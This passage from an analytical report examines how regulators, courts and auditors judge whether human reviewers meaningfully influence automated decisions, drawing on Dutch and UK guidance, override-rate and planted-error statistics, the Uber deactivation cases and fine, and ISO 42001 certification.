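The draft does not specify a minimum time. It says there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. To estimate the actual time, it suggests going through the process several times with the reviewers, using artificial data if necessary.

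The authority's refusal to specify a review time is defensible. A reviewer can spot a misplaced comma in seconds but may need an hour for a disputed tenancy history, and if the authority had named two minutes, many firms would have set their timers to two minutes. But without a specified time, an inspector has no figure to hold a firm to. The tenant-screening firm could answer all four questions truthfully and maintain that its cases are simple enough to review quickly.

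The answers are still useful because an inspector can check them against each other. If a manager says that each reviewer handles about 226 files in a seven-hour day and spends six minutes on each file, at least one of those figures is wrong.

The authority also asks whether reviewers can use their power to disagree. In another of its examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees that the software has picked the wrong person, but nobody has ever explained how to correct the system. The draft cites research on the Polish labour offices, where one adviser recalled a trainer, who had helped design the profiling tool, warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

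The part on governance contains most of the measures that produce numbers. An organisation can track its override rate and regularly give reviewers a case to decide entirely without the algorithm. It can also plant misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice, which the authority calls "mystery-shopping". It should count complaints and requests for human intervention. Elsewhere the authority suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in the group is suspect.

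An organisation can use cases decided without the algorithm as a baseline. If reviewers who work alone reach a different answer from the software in 8% of cases, but override it in only 0.5% of similar cases after seeing its answer, they are giving up most of their disagreements. This comparison is inexpensive and hard to dispute as a measurement, but it doesn't show who was right. Asking people to decide first doesn't solve the problem either. In the heart-sound trial that Neely described, physicians who formed their own view first did no better.

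### What happened after the consultation

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarizes responses to the draft from companies, public bodies, trade associations and academics. Several asked what legal status the final document would have, and several wanted clearer definitions of a "decision" and of a significant effect. Some suggested control questions to keep reviewers alert. One recommended writing down what a reviewer should do when in doubt about a result.

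Some respondents made the more fundamental objection that meaningful human intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in a way people understand, as with machine-learning systems that search for complex patterns. The draft had been more hopeful, describing the complexity of such systems as a possible problem and pointing to techniques under development that might give reviewers enough insight.

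The final version kept the four parts. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists AI literacy among its demands on reviewers, a term that respondents had raised but the draft had not used. It also lists manageable workloads and monitoring through override rates. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the document does not settle what counts as a decision or a significant effect, and promised further work on significant effects.

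The authority presents the contents as practical help, although Digital Policy Alert describes them as requirements. An organisation that ignores one of the suggestions has not necessarily broken the law, but it must still be able to show that its reviewers influence decisions.

In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax office, the Belastingdienst, for a plan covering the automated tools that select taxpayers as risks. One condition was that a selection should have significant consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention. According to the tax office's summary, the authority was concerned that this intervention did not always take place, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it. An organisation with good reviewers could therefore face the same complaint as one with no reviewers if its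 records are poor.

### The UK looks at each candidate

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applied that test to employers in a March 2026 report on recruitment.

In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether a person has real influence over a decision before it applies, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their software only supported decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that they were using it to make solely automated ones.

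The ICO's case study describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

On paper, this manager would do fairly well on many of the Dutch questions, because they have access to the candidates' answers, suitable training and the power to choose differently. The ICO's conclusion depends on what the manager did with the red candidates. The ICO wants meaningful involvement in "each decision about each candidate", so an employer can't offset careless rejections with careful interviews. The employer also can't count the specialists who configured the scoring model as human involvement, because they did that long before anyone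 applied.

The ICO's wider guidance is still unfinished. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft is meant to inform a statutory code of practice, so its wording could matter for some time.

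A parliamentary committee has since proposed a stricter standard. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, the chief scientific adviser at a UK government department, writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

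Independence is harder to achieve than influence. The radiologists who followed wrong ratings on mammograms were competent and free to disagree, but the suggested rating had changed what they thought they saw. An organisation that took the committee's wording literally would have to give reviewers time to form their own view, and would need some evidence that they had formed one.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations in the committee's report, including a dedicated AI Bill and a regulator. The report is not law. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond passed with no commitments.

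### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect because most systems already log it. The Dutch authority calls it a starting point for further investigation, and the arithmetic supports treating it as no more than that.

If reviewers never change a correct output, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. An override rate of 1% can occur when the system is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch every error, or when it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch a tenth of the errors.

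Real reviewers do change some correct outputs, so the full formula has a second term:

**Override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f**

As before, e is the error rate and d the detection rate. The new letter, f, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The override rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns, and very different teams can produce the same one. These three each review 10,000 decisions:

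| | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, excellent reviewers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Poor system, weak reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1% |
| Accurate system, reviewers who change the wrong cases | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |

The third team does more harm than good, yet its figure is the same as the first team's. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would make this worse, because staff could meet it by rejecting files at random.

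The override rate is more informative alongside a separate estimate of the error rate. Suppose the lender from earlier has specialists recheck 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, and they find 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. If its reviewers override 0.5% of outputs, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, even if every override is right. Because of sampling error, the true ceiling could be anywhere from about 16% to 39%, but even at 39% the reviewers would miss most errors. At six minutes per file, the recheck takes 100 hours, or about 14 working days for one person.

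Comparing reviewers can also help, provided the software assigns cases to them at random. If nine reviewers override between 2% and 3% of their cases and the tenth overrides 0.1%, a supervisor has a reason to talk to the tenth, but doesn't yet know who is right.

### Planting errors

A planted-error test measures the detection rate directly. The lender alters 100 files so that the system's output is definitely wrong, mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60, the estimated detection rate is 60%.

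Another 100 files would probably have given a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives an interval of about 50% to 69%. If people reviewed all 40,000 of the lender's daily decisions, they would miss about 250 to 400 of the 800 errors each day.

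The width of the interval matters if anyone sets a pass mark. With 60 out of 100, the lender has fairly clearly missed a target of 70%, but nobody could say whether it has met a target of 60%.

Quadrupling the number of planted files only halves the width of the interval. Catching 15 out of 25 gives a range of about 41% to 77%, and catching 240 out of 400 gives 55% to 65%. The results are close to useless for judging individuals. If the lender divides 100 planted files among 20 reviewers, each gets five, and someone who catches three could have a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. A manager who disciplined staff on that basis would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

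The interval also allows only for chance, not for a poor choice of test errors, which can distort the result more. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of misread incomes but only 20% of subtler mistakes, such as merging the records of two applicants with the same name. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 55%. If nine in ten of the system's real errors are of the subtle kind, the true rate is 27%.

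A lender can test reviewers with planted errors only when it knows the right answer, so the test can't cover predictions such as an applicant's risk of default. It measures only how well reviewers catch mistakes that somebody can recognise.

The lender should also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs during the test, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

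A planted error in live work can hurt someone if the reviewer misses it. The lender can prevent this by using invented applicants or restoring the correct output before the decision goes out, but both take some engineering. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, avoids the danger by confining its forced-error mode to test environments. This mode generates deliberate mistakes to see whether the overseer reacts. The restriction is clearly right for the insulin pump in AESIA's worked example, where a doctor who overlooked a planted overdose could injure a patient. The drawback is that people usually know when they are in a test environment.

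### When reviewers know about the test

Reviewers tend to slow down when they expect a test. If the lender announced a test week, its reviewers might catch 60% of the planted errors, compared with 30% in an ordinary week. Managers would then expect full review to miss 320 of the 800 daily errors, when in an ordinary week it would miss 560.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files. Invented applicants often have no earlier history with the lender, and a careless tester might reuse the same address or insert all the files on the first Monday of the month. Reviewers who notice the pattern can score very well without getting better at catching real errors. Others protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly odd, which raises the detection rate but also turns away applicants whose files were correct.

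An unannounced test can also change how reviewers perform if it makes errors too common. The lender's 20 reviewers can check 1,400 files a day. If 100 of those are planted files with errors, about 9% of the day's files contain an error instead of the usual 2%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the reviewers may do better that day than usual. Spreading the 100 files over a month of 28,000 cases largely avoids this.

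Anthropic dealt with the problem by hiding its dangerous command in what looked to the testers like a coding study. An employer can't disguise its employees' daily work that way for long, but it may not need to. In the incentive model of Yin and colleagues, planted errors work because reviewers know that some exist and that they will be rewarded for catching them. If the lender plants errors all year, tells staff about them and keeps the timing secret, any extra care becomes part of ordinary review, so the test measures how reviewers normally work.

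The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. It says organisations can help prevent this through how they conduct and explain the monitoring. A reasonable start would be to use the results to adjust workloads and screens before looking for someone to blame, especially as the results are such weak evidence about individuals.

### Checklists and experiments

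All of this takes a good deal more work than ticking boxes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this trade-off well for Article 14 of the AI Act, though it is a short position paper with no experiment of its own.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This check is quick, and a small company can afford it. But the lender could pass with reviewers who catch only 20% of errors. The checklist could also grow indefinitely, since there is always another item to add, such as staff qualifications or maximum shift length.

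The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, override them correctly and intervene when they should. An organisation could also compare two designs, for example by giving half its reviewers one type of explanation and the other half another. Langer and colleagues see this as the way to show that oversight is effective, but it is difficult. Someone has to know how to run such studies, and the findings may not carry over from hiring to medicine. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a software update or the departure of half the team might make last year's result worthless.

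They suggest combining the two by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. One could object that a checklist often gives a clear but wrong answer. The stakes might be a better trigger. A lender refusing mortgages would then have to run a planted-error test even if its paperwork was perfect, while a company whose software sorts low-risk requests could use only the checklist.

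With either method, someone still has to decide what a correct result is. Langer and colleagues note that an organisation cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so overseers may have no agreed standard to apply. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially when auditors accept justifications written afterwards. For example, a firm that gives reviewers one minute per file could later argue that this was the best available option.

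This is a reason to set the pass mark before the test. If the lender writes in January that a detection rate below 70% will lead to smaller caseloads, it can't easily decide in June that 60% is good enough. The same applies to a regulator, and none of the authorities discussed here has named a detection rate it would accept.

### When no achievable staffing would pass

An organisation can often fix weak review with more time, better screens, training or a healthier culture, and the guidance mostly assumes that it can. But if the lender tests the process before launch and measures how long reviewers need, as the Dutch authority advises, it will still find that they need six minutes per file. At that rate the lender needs 571 reviewers, and it has the money for 20.

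The authority's questions have brought out the right facts, but the draft says little about what the lender should do with them. It says the organisation must adjust the process as needed. It also warns against "tunnel vision", because a long list of questions about reviewers can hide the possibility that using the algorithm is itself the mistake. It does not specify when a lender should reduce its volume or leave the system off.

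The ICO gives a clearer answer, partly because British law allows more flexibility. An employer that can't provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate may treat its decisions as solely automated and apply the legal safeguards, including information about the decision and the chance to contest it. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data. This approach is more honest than counting a glance at the candidates marked red as review, but it gives up case-by-case review. In the EU, a lender could take this approach only under one of Article 22's exceptions.

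Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that people "rarely (if ever)" question whether appropriate oversight is possible in a given system. Their paper is about AI agents, but the remark also applies to much older software. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often assume people can do things that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

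One of the Joint Committee's proposals, Rijo reports, would require approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone provides or deploys them. The approving body could at least ask for the staffing calculation, and it could refuse a system that depends on 571 reviewers when the applicant plans to hire 20. Without such a body, the lender decides for itself how to handle the shortfall.

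## What courts and regulators have punished

Few cases show what happens to organisations that go ahead without a proper human review. Most are European, and the two most important concern Uber, whose software blocks drivers it flags for suspected fraud. In one, Uber had human reviewers but could not show that they influenced anything. In the other, the Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement and fined the company €824.99 million.

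### The reviewers in Kraków

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Under their protocols, they were to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

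On paper, Uber's review step was better than most, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted it in March 2021. Uber explained that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree. Based on that explanation, the court held that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. Early that year, the same court had also ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers. But that judgment is little evidence about review, because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

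On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the reviewers were in Kraków and that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and the decision on whether to make it permanent.

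The fourth driver lost because the court considered Uber's undisputed statement that its staff had interviewed the driver before closing the account enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is imperfect proof, since the interviewer may have no power to change anything. But it lets a driver explain something missing from the software's data, which two employees reading the same fraud signal in Kraków could easily both miss.

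Later accounts tend to overstate what the judges found. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says the court found that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act. The court's actual finding was narrower, that Uber had not shown the reviews were more than symbolic. Nobody timed the reviewers or tested whether they caught wrongly flagged drivers. A company with equally passive reviewers and better records might have won.

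### What the drivers won

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions, including the factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. It did not fine the company. Uber had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court held that these concerns did not justify withholding everything.

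In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023), the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš criticizes the court for confining the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR to solely automated decisions. The article's wording also allows a broader reading, and Austria's data protection authority had adopted one in 2020, when it granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

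On the Amsterdam court's narrower reading, the fourth driver's interview also cost that driver the right to an explanation.

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber, despite the order, had still told two of the drivers nothing about the automated part of the decisions. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber had supplied more information only about its human review, which the appeal court had already discounted. It also tried to argue again that the decisions were not automated. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, and the judge refused to cap them.

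The judge accepted Uber's explanation to another driver, according to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). An automated rule had compared his completed rides with the cancelled rides for which he had collected a fee, and there were too many cancellations in a short period. Uber didn't have to reveal the exact ratio that triggered the rule, because drivers could then cheat while staying just below it. The court did not consider whether any of the three drivers had committed fraud.

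Three years of litigation over the quality of Uber's human review ended with daily penalties against the company for failing to explain its software, but no court penalised it for employing reviewers who made no visible difference.

### The fine of August 2026

The second case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber twice as a result of the same complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

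The third fine concerned deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. It temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to take unnecessary detours or accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block, and persistently low ones to a permanent one. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", in CNIL's words, and concluded that Uber had breached Article 22. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not sufficiently informing drivers about the automated decisions.

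The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority confirmed it four days later. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring users' data to the United States. The law caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, calculated that Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, a little under half the maximum. The published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was for the lack of human review.

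#### Uber's reply

Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions, but the authority says that a computer sometimes made them when ratings were low. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It pointed to policies that provide for human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension.

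It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it said, 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated because of low ratings. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them, which does look excessive. But the count covers only one year of the 2018 to 2022 period and leaves out drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. There may be far more of those drivers. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published a total.

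Uber has appealed the fine, so the amount may well change. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary dated 8 October 2026, states that there is no final judicial decision yet and that Uber has stopped the violations. According to PPC Land, a May 2026 analysis found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

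#### Blocking first and asking later

If the courts uphold the decision, its treatment of temporary suspensions may matter more than the size of the penalty. Many firms that worry about fraud let software act immediately and have a person check afterwards. That is a sensible way to deal with a fast threat, and Uber's defence that suspensions were brief relies on similar reasoning. The authority answers that a blocked driver loses income immediately. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

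A company that blocks drivers before a human reviews the decision therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, or has to argue that the block is too short or minor to affect anyone significantly. That argument might work for an hour's block on a quiet afternoon, but it would be hard to make for a week's block, since many drivers pay rent out of that week's fares.

The fine also did not cover permanent deactivation for fraud, the type of decision that the appeal court had criticised in 2023 and on which the two employees in Kraków had to agree. CNIL's list includes only temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, but both temporary and permanent deactivation for low ratings. The Dutch authority did not need to decide how much a reviewer must contribute, because it found no reviewer in the cases it punished.

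### Drivers who want compensation

Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers. The group had helped the French drivers obtain data about the decisions. A Dutch foundation, Stichting WIE International, has brought a separate collective action against Uber, also based on data protection law.

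In the Dutch action over pay, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set the driver's pay for each ride and choose which driver to offer it to. The foundation says no human intervenes and no exception applies. It also objects to Uber using drivers' data to train its algorithms and transferring data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants to represent everyone who has driven for Uber at least once since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

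Economists hired by the foundation estimated that hourly earnings had fallen for 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337. These are preliminary estimates made for one side in a lawsuit. Even if they are right, the drivers still have to show that unlawful automation caused the loss and that they would have earned more under a human dispatcher or a simpler pricing formula.

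This lawsuit may matter more than the fine for cases where human review is impossible. Uber made only 126 deactivations for low ratings in 2021, so a person could have reviewed each one, but nobody could approve the price of every ride while the passenger waits. If the court accepts that each price is a significant decision, Uber could not comply by hiring reviewers and would have to rely on an exception or set its prices another way.

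Uber can argue that a single fare is too small to affect anyone significantly. The drivers would presumably reply that the fares together make up their income. A companion ruling from April 2023 gives them some support. In it, the Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's systems for matching rides and setting prices and, according to Metikoš, largely granted the drivers' requests for an explanation. The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions with serious effects, so it seems to have concluded that at least some of these systems made such decisions.

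### Hamburg, Italy and Austria

Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several people with good credit records, and when they asked why, the company did not explain properly. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. The company could have avoided this fine by fully explaining the refusals, even if no human had reviewed them.

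Italy's data protection authority has fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, twice. In 2021 it imposed €2.6 million over a scoring system that gave some riders priority when they booked shifts. Riders with low scores could lose access to work, and Foodinho had neither adequately informed riders about the system nor given them a way to reach a human and contest the result. Foodinho challenged the fine, and the dispute reached Italy's Court of Cassation. The second fine, €5 million in November 2024, followed an investigation that began after a rider died in a road accident in Florence and the platform sent a message saying it had deactivated his account. The authority again found fault with the automated decisions, and it also found other breaches, including in how Foodinho handled riders' location data.

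In both Italian decisions the human was missing even after the fact, so Foodinho had failed to provide even review on request.

Austria's public employment service, AMS, planned to use an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which would affect the help they received. Counsellors could change a jobseeker's group, but the country's data protection authority feared that busy counsellors would simply adopt the algorithm's result. Partly for this reason, it prohibited the system in August 2020, before the planned nationwide launch.

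The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that counsellors made the final decision and that AMS had instructions and training to keep them from adopting the computer's result without question. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It applied the test from the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice had decided two weeks earlier, and asked whether the counsellors' choices would depend heavily on the computed chances.

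Under that test, an instruction alone is not enough. AMS could tell counsellors to think for themselves, but that would not show how often they would do so with another jobseeker waiting. The Polish counsellors also had the power to disagree, but they changed only one profile in 170. An employer that relies on such instructions would do well to keep evidence that staff follow them. An authority that wants to ban a system before launch has no behaviour to observe yet.

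### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by their main fault. Some belong in more than one group, since a company that hides its automation often fails to explain it too.

| Main fault | Case | What the court or authority objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human at all | Uber, Netherlands, 2026 | Software deactivated drivers by itself, and Uber did not inform them sufficiently | €824.99 million, under appeal |
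| No human at all | Foodinho, Italy, 2021 and 2024 | Riders' work depended on automated scores and decisions, with no proper way to reach a human | €2.6 million and €5 million, the first after litigation over the fine |
| A human without influence | Uber, Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Uber could not show that two reviewers affected the decision | Order to give information, no fine |
| A human without influence | AMS, Austria, 2020 to 2023 | Counsellors might follow the computed chances too closely | A ban, then a judgment lifting it, which the higher court set aside. No fine |
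| Missing information | Hamburg financial company, 2025 | Applicants got no adequate reasons for automated refusals | €492,000 |
| Missing information | Uber, Amsterdam District Court, 2023 | Uber did not explain its automated fraud flags as ordered | €584,000 in penalty payments by October 2023 |

The large fines are all in the first group and total about €833 million. The Uber fine makes up 99% of that, but it is large mainly because Uber is a large company, so it would be rash to infer a standard penalty from it. None of the cases about human reviewers without influence led to a fine, even though much official guidance warns against token reviewers.

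One reason is that cases in the first group are easier to prove. An investigator who finds no reviewer in the process can stop there. To prove that a reviewer had no influence, the investigator has to look at workloads, screens and overrides, and answer the company's argument that the reviewers agreed with the software because it was right. The Amsterdam court could avoid most of this work because Uber had to explain its own process and didn't.

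Only two of the six entries examine what reviewers contribute, and in the Austrian one the reviewers had not started work. PPC Land lists several other recent Article 22 disputes, but they concern the scoring itself. They include an Austrian ruling against automated credit scoring in 2025 and a Berlin judgment in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. The Cigna litigation may produce findings on how fast doctors signed denials, but those findings would be under American law.

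Since 2024, Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has been able to hear claims that a platform unfairly deactivated a worker. The tribunal can ask directly whether the decision was fair, so a platform gains less by showing that a person took part. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider after human employees had ignored his views and focused on a customer rating below 85%. The tribunal called this approach "illogical and arbitrary". The Fair Work Commission (2025) also ordered Uber to reactivate a driver and restore his lost pay, although Uber alleged serious misconduct.

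These remedies are small compared with €825 million, but they go to the worker and are available for a bad review even when humans carried it out. A European driver facing the same kind of review would first have to argue that the humans' involvement did not count.

Authorities have not yet enforced Article 14 of the AI Act, because its duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Nobody knows whether they will punish a provider whose overseers have a working stop button but no time to use it.

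### Do large fines buy real review?

On an optimistic reading, the Uber fine will lead companies to hire people who can change a decision. A little evidence supports this. Uber has stopped the conduct that the Dutch authority punished, and its policies now promise human involvement. In its deactivation policy for Colorado, Uber (2025) says that drivers should be able to request a review of any decision that removes their access for more than seven days, except in the most serious cases. The Hamburg company also improved its procedures while the commissioner was investigating it.

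But the timing in Uber's case doesn't fit this reading well, because the conduct covered by the fine ended in 2022 and the fine came in 2026. The complaint or the investigation may have persuaded Uber to change, or Uber may have had other reasons. The European Data Protection Board also doesn't explain in its summary how Uber stopped. Uber could have added careful reviewers, added hurried ones, or suspended fewer people. The Colorado policy applies in another country and promises review only on request, and Hamburg's improvements followed a case about explanations.

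Smaller penalties have had less visible effect. Uber let a penalty of €4,000 a day accumulate for months while it defended its trade secrets. A full year at that rate would cost €1.46 million, which a company with a turnover of €44.5 billion can easily afford.

A pessimist would expect companies to add a nominal reviewer, because the largest fine so far went to a company that had no human in the process. The evidence for this is mostly about incentives. In 2021, the district court accepted Uber's two reviewers based on the company's own description. The appeal court's reading of Article 15 favors any company whose reviewer counts as real human involvement. When Uber had to explain its algorithm in 2023, it provided more information about its human reviewers.

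Suppose the lender from earlier has a turnover of €1 billion and each reviewer costs €50,000 a year. Going from 20 reviewers to the 571 it needs would cost about €27.6 million a year. A fine at Uber's rate of 1.85% of turnover would be a one-time cost of €18.5 million, and the legal maximum would be €40 million. The lender would also be fined only if it were caught, and PPC Land cites statistics showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. On money alone, even the risk of a record fine doesn't justify paying for full review. Keeping 20 people to click through the files costs €1 million a year and makes an investigation harder.

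The calculation leaves out orders to stop, compensation claims and bad publicity, any of which could cost the lender more than the fine. It also assumes that a nominal reviewer works as a defence, but in 2023 that defence failed in the cases of three out of four drivers. A lender with poor records may struggle to show a judge what the reviewer did. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a court may also treat the score itself as the decision, whoever signs the refusal.

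Nobody has published a count of reviewers hired, or of minutes spent per case, before and after one of these decisions, so there is no direct proof of either reading. The incentives make the pessimistic one more likely, at least until an authority fines a company that had reviewers and uses the company's records to show that they made no difference. The Dutch authority has already published most of the questions an authority would need to ask to show this.

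## What an ISO 42001 certificate shows about human review

Few companies will face an investigation like Uber's, but many have to persuade a customer that they keep their AI systems under control. Some do this with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *ISO 42001 Evidence*, an auditor's guide published by the access-control software company Teleport, says that some deals stall until the supplier can demonstrate this control. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, reports that Microsoft requires the certificate from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

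ISO 42001 doesn't require people to check what the software decides, though a customer who sees the certificate may assume that they do. An auditor can approve a review step in which nobody reads anything.

### From scope to certificate

The company first decides what the certificate will cover. Clause 4.3 of the standard requires it to set the boundaries of its AI management system and write them down (Bureau of Indian Standards, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023*, 2024, an identical Indian edition). The system may cover only part of an organisation. A bank could include its customer-service chatbot and leave out the software that refuses loans, and its certificate would then not cover loan refusals.

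Next, the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, then estimates how likely each risk is and how it would affect the company, individuals and society. It also carries out an impact assessment of how the system's use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

The company then chooses its controls, the measures meant to limit those risks. It compares them with the list in Annex A of the standard to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs and explains why it included some and left others out. Management has to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

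The outside auditors arrive only after that. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes their work from the perspective of Schellman, an audit firm. In the first stage, which takes a day or two, they mostly read documents, including the scope, the policies and the Statement of Applicability. The second stage usually follows four to twelve weeks later and lasts from three days to nine or more. In this stage, the auditors interview staff and check whether the company does what its documents describe.

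The second stage covers every Annex A control in scope, but auditors look at only a sample of the records for each. If all 38 controls are in scope, one auditor working three eight-hour days has about 38 minutes per control, and that leaves no time for the rest of the standard.

Once the company has dealt with any failings, it gets a certificate that lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit, which often covers only some of the controls, and a full audit is due when the certificate runs out. A review step that neither surveillance audit covers could go unexamined until the full audit.

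### Where the standard mentions human oversight

None of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions human oversight. The closest is A.9.3, which requires the organisation to "identify and document objectives to guide the responsible use of AI systems". Human reviewers appear only in Annex B, which offers guidance on each control. For A.9.3, it recommends deciding at which stages to build in meaningful human oversight. That oversight "can include" reviewers who check the system's outputs and have the authority to override them. Other parts of Annex B suggest assigning oversight roles, describing oversight in the impact assessment and telling users how and when to override the system.

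Both annexes carry the label "normative", which usually marks the binding parts of a standard, so it is easy to see why commercial guides disagree about them. The wording inside the annexes is looser than the label suggests:

| Part of the standard | What it contains on human oversight | May the organisation leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 4 to 10 | No requirement for human oversight, but general duties on competence, monitoring and correction | No |
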